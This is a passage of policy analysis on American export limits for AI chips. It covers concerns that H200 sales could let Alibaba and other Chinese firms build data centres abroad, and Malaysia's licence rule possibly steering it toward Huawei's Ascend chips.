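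In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any company based in China owned and ran a data center abroad with a large cluster of AI chips. But he worried that large H200 sales could give Alibaba and others enough chips to build such data centers and compete with American cloud companies. This would benefit Nvidia, because the data centers would use its chips, but not Microsoft or Amazon.

American limits on chip sales to other countries may help Huawei's exports more than the limits on sales to China do. Since November 2026, Malaysia has needed an American license for advanced Nvidia chips, except those going to American-owned companies. If the Malaysian government chooses Huawei's Ascend chips because a license is slow or uncertain, Huawei will have gained a customer because of American policy, but selling Nvidia's H200s to Chinese companies would not have prevented that.
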